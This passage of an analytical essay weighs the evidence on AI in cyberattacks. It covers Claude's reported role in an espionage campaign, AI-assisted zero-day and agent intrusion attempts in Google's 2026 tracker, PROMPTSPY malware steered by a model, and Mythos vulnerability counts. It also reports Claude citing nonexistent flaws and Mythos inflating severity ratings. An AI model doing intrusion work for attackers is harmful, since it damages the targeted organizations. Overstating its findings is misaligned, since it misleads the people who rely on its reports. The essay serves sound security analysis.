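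Beaumont also made a broad claim, that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". The evidence quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* is that incident responders keep finding attackers getting in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This suggests that attackers rarely needed AI to discover a new way in, but it can't show how many used AI to write code or to exploit unpatched devices faster. With the study withdrawn, the share of ransomware attacks that used AI is unknown.

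### Claude in an espionage campaign

Anthropic had much more direct evidence for its November 2025 claim, because the attackers had used its own service. It reported that an espionage group had used Claude against about 30 targets, and that the model had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the attackers built software that connected Claude to their tools and used the model to explore networks, develop exploits, plan lateral movement and handle stolen data. People chose the targets and made the key decisions. They also had to check the model's findings, because Claude sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist or described the targets' data wrongly.

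Critics objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same attackers and check the account. Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI companies and security vendors in general, whose reports mostly rely on data that outsiders can't see. They note that, by Anthropic's description, the group used Claude to run common open-source tools on a larger scale, with no new kind of attack. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that such operations often fail.

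The basic account is still believable. On Irregular's private set of hard tasks, which involve finding flaws and developing complete exploits, the leading models' success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late that year. The models' continuing trouble with long attacks also fits the division of labor in the campaign. But none of this confirms the figure of 80% to 90%.

### Why a share of the work is not a measure of skill

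Even if the figure is right, it does not show how good Claude was at hacking. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions. The model does 850 of them, such as scanning machines and reading files, and people do the other 150, so the model's share is 85%. A worse model whose first try always fails would have to do everything twice. It would do 1,700 actions out of 1,850, and its share would rise to 92%.

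The share also depends on what is counted. As with the early attempts on The Last Ones, the share of steps can be much larger than the share of human working time, and counting individual commands would probably give another figure. A high share of requests is not evidence of hacking skill, because a conventional scanner can send nearly all the requests in an attack.

A few human decisions can also matter more than thousands of automated actions. If the people in the espionage campaign had let Claude act on vulnerabilities that did not exist, the attack might have stalled. The model's skill would be easier to judge if it were known which targets it broke into, how well they were defended and what would have happened had the people stopped helping. The number of targets does not show this, because the group could attack 30 organizations without breaking into all of them.

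A high share still matters because a small team can attack more organizations at once when a model does most of the routine work, even if none of the steps is difficult. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore more informative about the human labor an attack requires than about the model's ability.

### Attacks reported in 2026

The opposite may have happened a few months later, with AI doing a small part of the work but perhaps the hardest part. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to use a zero-day against many organizations. The vulnerability let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google worked with the tool's maker to stop the plan and thinks the exploit may never have been used.

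Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the vulnerability and write the exploit. It bases this on the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the vulnerability, since a person could have found it and then had a model write the exploit. Google also argues that language models are good at spotting this type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. The exploit was not enough to break in on its own, because it required a valid username and password.

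In another case, a group that Google suspects has links to China used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents explored the targets and looked for vulnerabilities with little human oversight. Google reports no successful break-in, so the case shows that attackers were trying agents on real organizations, but not how well the agents worked. Google also saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them.

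PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses a lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The program sends the model a description of the screen, and the model replies with where to tap or swipe. Someone had already installed the program on the phone, so the model only had to operate the phone's menus. This is useful to an attacker, but it requires much less skill than finding a way into the phone. The program also needs a connection to Google's service, unlike the malware that Hortea and colleagues imagined, which would carry its own small model.

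These cases are better evidence of real use than the advertisements for WormGPT. But none of them shows an agent breaking into a defended organization from start to finish without help.

### The 23,019 possible flaws

Claims about finding vulnerabilities are easier to check, because the people who maintain the software can examine each report. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts as of May 22, 2026:

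| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reports received by maintainers | 1,596 |
| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixes completed | 97 |
| Public security advisories | 88 |

The outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the reports they reviewed. If those reports were a random sample, this figure would estimate the model's precision to within about 1.3 percentage points. But Echo, the software security company that compiled the figures, points out that the sample was probably not random, since Anthropic had good reason to send out the most promising reports first.

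The 90.8% covers only the reviewed reports, and without knowing how Anthropic chose them, one can't say much about the rest. If all 21,119 unreviewed reports were false, 7.5% of the total would be real, and if all of them were real, 99.2% would be. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* had made the same objection in April, comparing Anthropic's published successes to a "highlight reel". Reviewing a few hundred reports chosen at random would largely settle the question.

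However, at least 1,726 of the reports described real vulnerabilities, which is impressive whatever the false-alarm rate turns out to be. The small number of fixes is not strong evidence against the model, because maintainers need time to repair their software. Anthropic had confirmed further vulnerabilities but held them back because it and its partners did not have enough people to process them.

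Mythos Preview was much worse at judging how serious the vulnerabilities were. By May, 27 of the published ones had entries in the CVE catalogue. The model had rated eight of them critical, the highest level, but maintainers and independent scorers agreed with only one of those ratings. Of the 27 ratings, 14 were wrong, 13 of them too high.

In one case, the model reported that an attacker could take control of other users' work in Temporal, a program for running automated tasks. The model had found a real mistake in the code, but its report overstated what an attacker could do with it. The maintainers rated the vulnerability as low severity because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password.

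Anthropic had reported in April that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. The agreement rate for the 27 published vulnerabilities was 48%. The two sets of cases may have differed, but maintainers also know more than outside contractors about how people use their software.

### One flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox

Mythos Preview's results on curl and Firefox seem to contradict each other. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found one low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. But in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, an unusually large number, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them.

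Both results can be true because the number of flaws a model finds depends on how many there are to find:

flaws found = flaws present × share of them found

Suppose a model finds half the flaws in any program. If curl has two flaws left and Firefox has 542, the model will find one in curl and 271 in Firefox. These totals are invented, since nobody knows how many flaws either program has, but they show that the same model could produce both results while being equally good at finding flaws in both programs.

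Curl probably had fewer flaws to find than a browser. It is a much smaller program with a narrower job, while a browser has to run code from any website a person visits. Experts had also examined curl exceptionally thoroughly, and other AI tools had already found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in it, which left fewer easy ones for Mythos Preview to find. The curl result is therefore decent evidence that Mythos Preview could not find many serious flaws in a small, well-checked program, but poor evidence about how it would do on most software.

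The Firefox result also has limits. The 271 flaws make up 64% of that month's fixes, not 64% of all the flaws in Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 earlier, but Mozilla and Anthropic may have put far more effort into the later search, so the difference could partly reflect more computing time and more people. Neither count shows how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

### What different observers can see

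Reports from the field are incomplete in different ways, depending on who makes them:

| Observer | Sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | how people use its own models | use of other models, and events inside the victim's network |
| Security company | files and traces from attacks | how the attacker made the files, and attacks that left no trace |
| Forum researcher | what criminals discuss and sell | groups that keep quiet |
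| Software maintainer | reports that reach the project | false alarms that someone removed earlier |

Small and open-weight models are especially hard to study in real attacks because attackers can run them on their own computers, where no AI company has a record of their requests. Anthropic could observe the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service, and investigators identified the model behind PROMPTSPY from the program's requests to Google. The known cases are therefore better evidence about commercial models than about models that attackers can run privately, and a lack of reported attacks with small models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

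Human help is also often hidden. Someone who studies a script after an attack usually can't tell how many failed versions came before it, or whether a person corrected the final one. Maintainers who receive a clear, accurate report from Anthropic may not see how much work people did to check it. In both cases, the model can look more reliable than it would on its own.

Most of the observers also have a commercial interest in what they report. SlashNext, Safe Security and Palo Alto Networks all benefit when customers worry about AI attacks, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models. Their reports can still be true. Anthropic published the espionage case even though it showed that attackers had misused its product, and its account included the model's mistakes. But a company can choose which cases to publish, and a report of a failed AI attack would attract far less attention.

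Reports of attacks also lag behind the models, because investigators have to discover and study an attack before they can publish, and the attackers may have used an older model. Google's report came out in May 2026, three months before OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level of hacking ability. The cases in Google's report therefore can't show what attackers could do with a model as strong as Astra.
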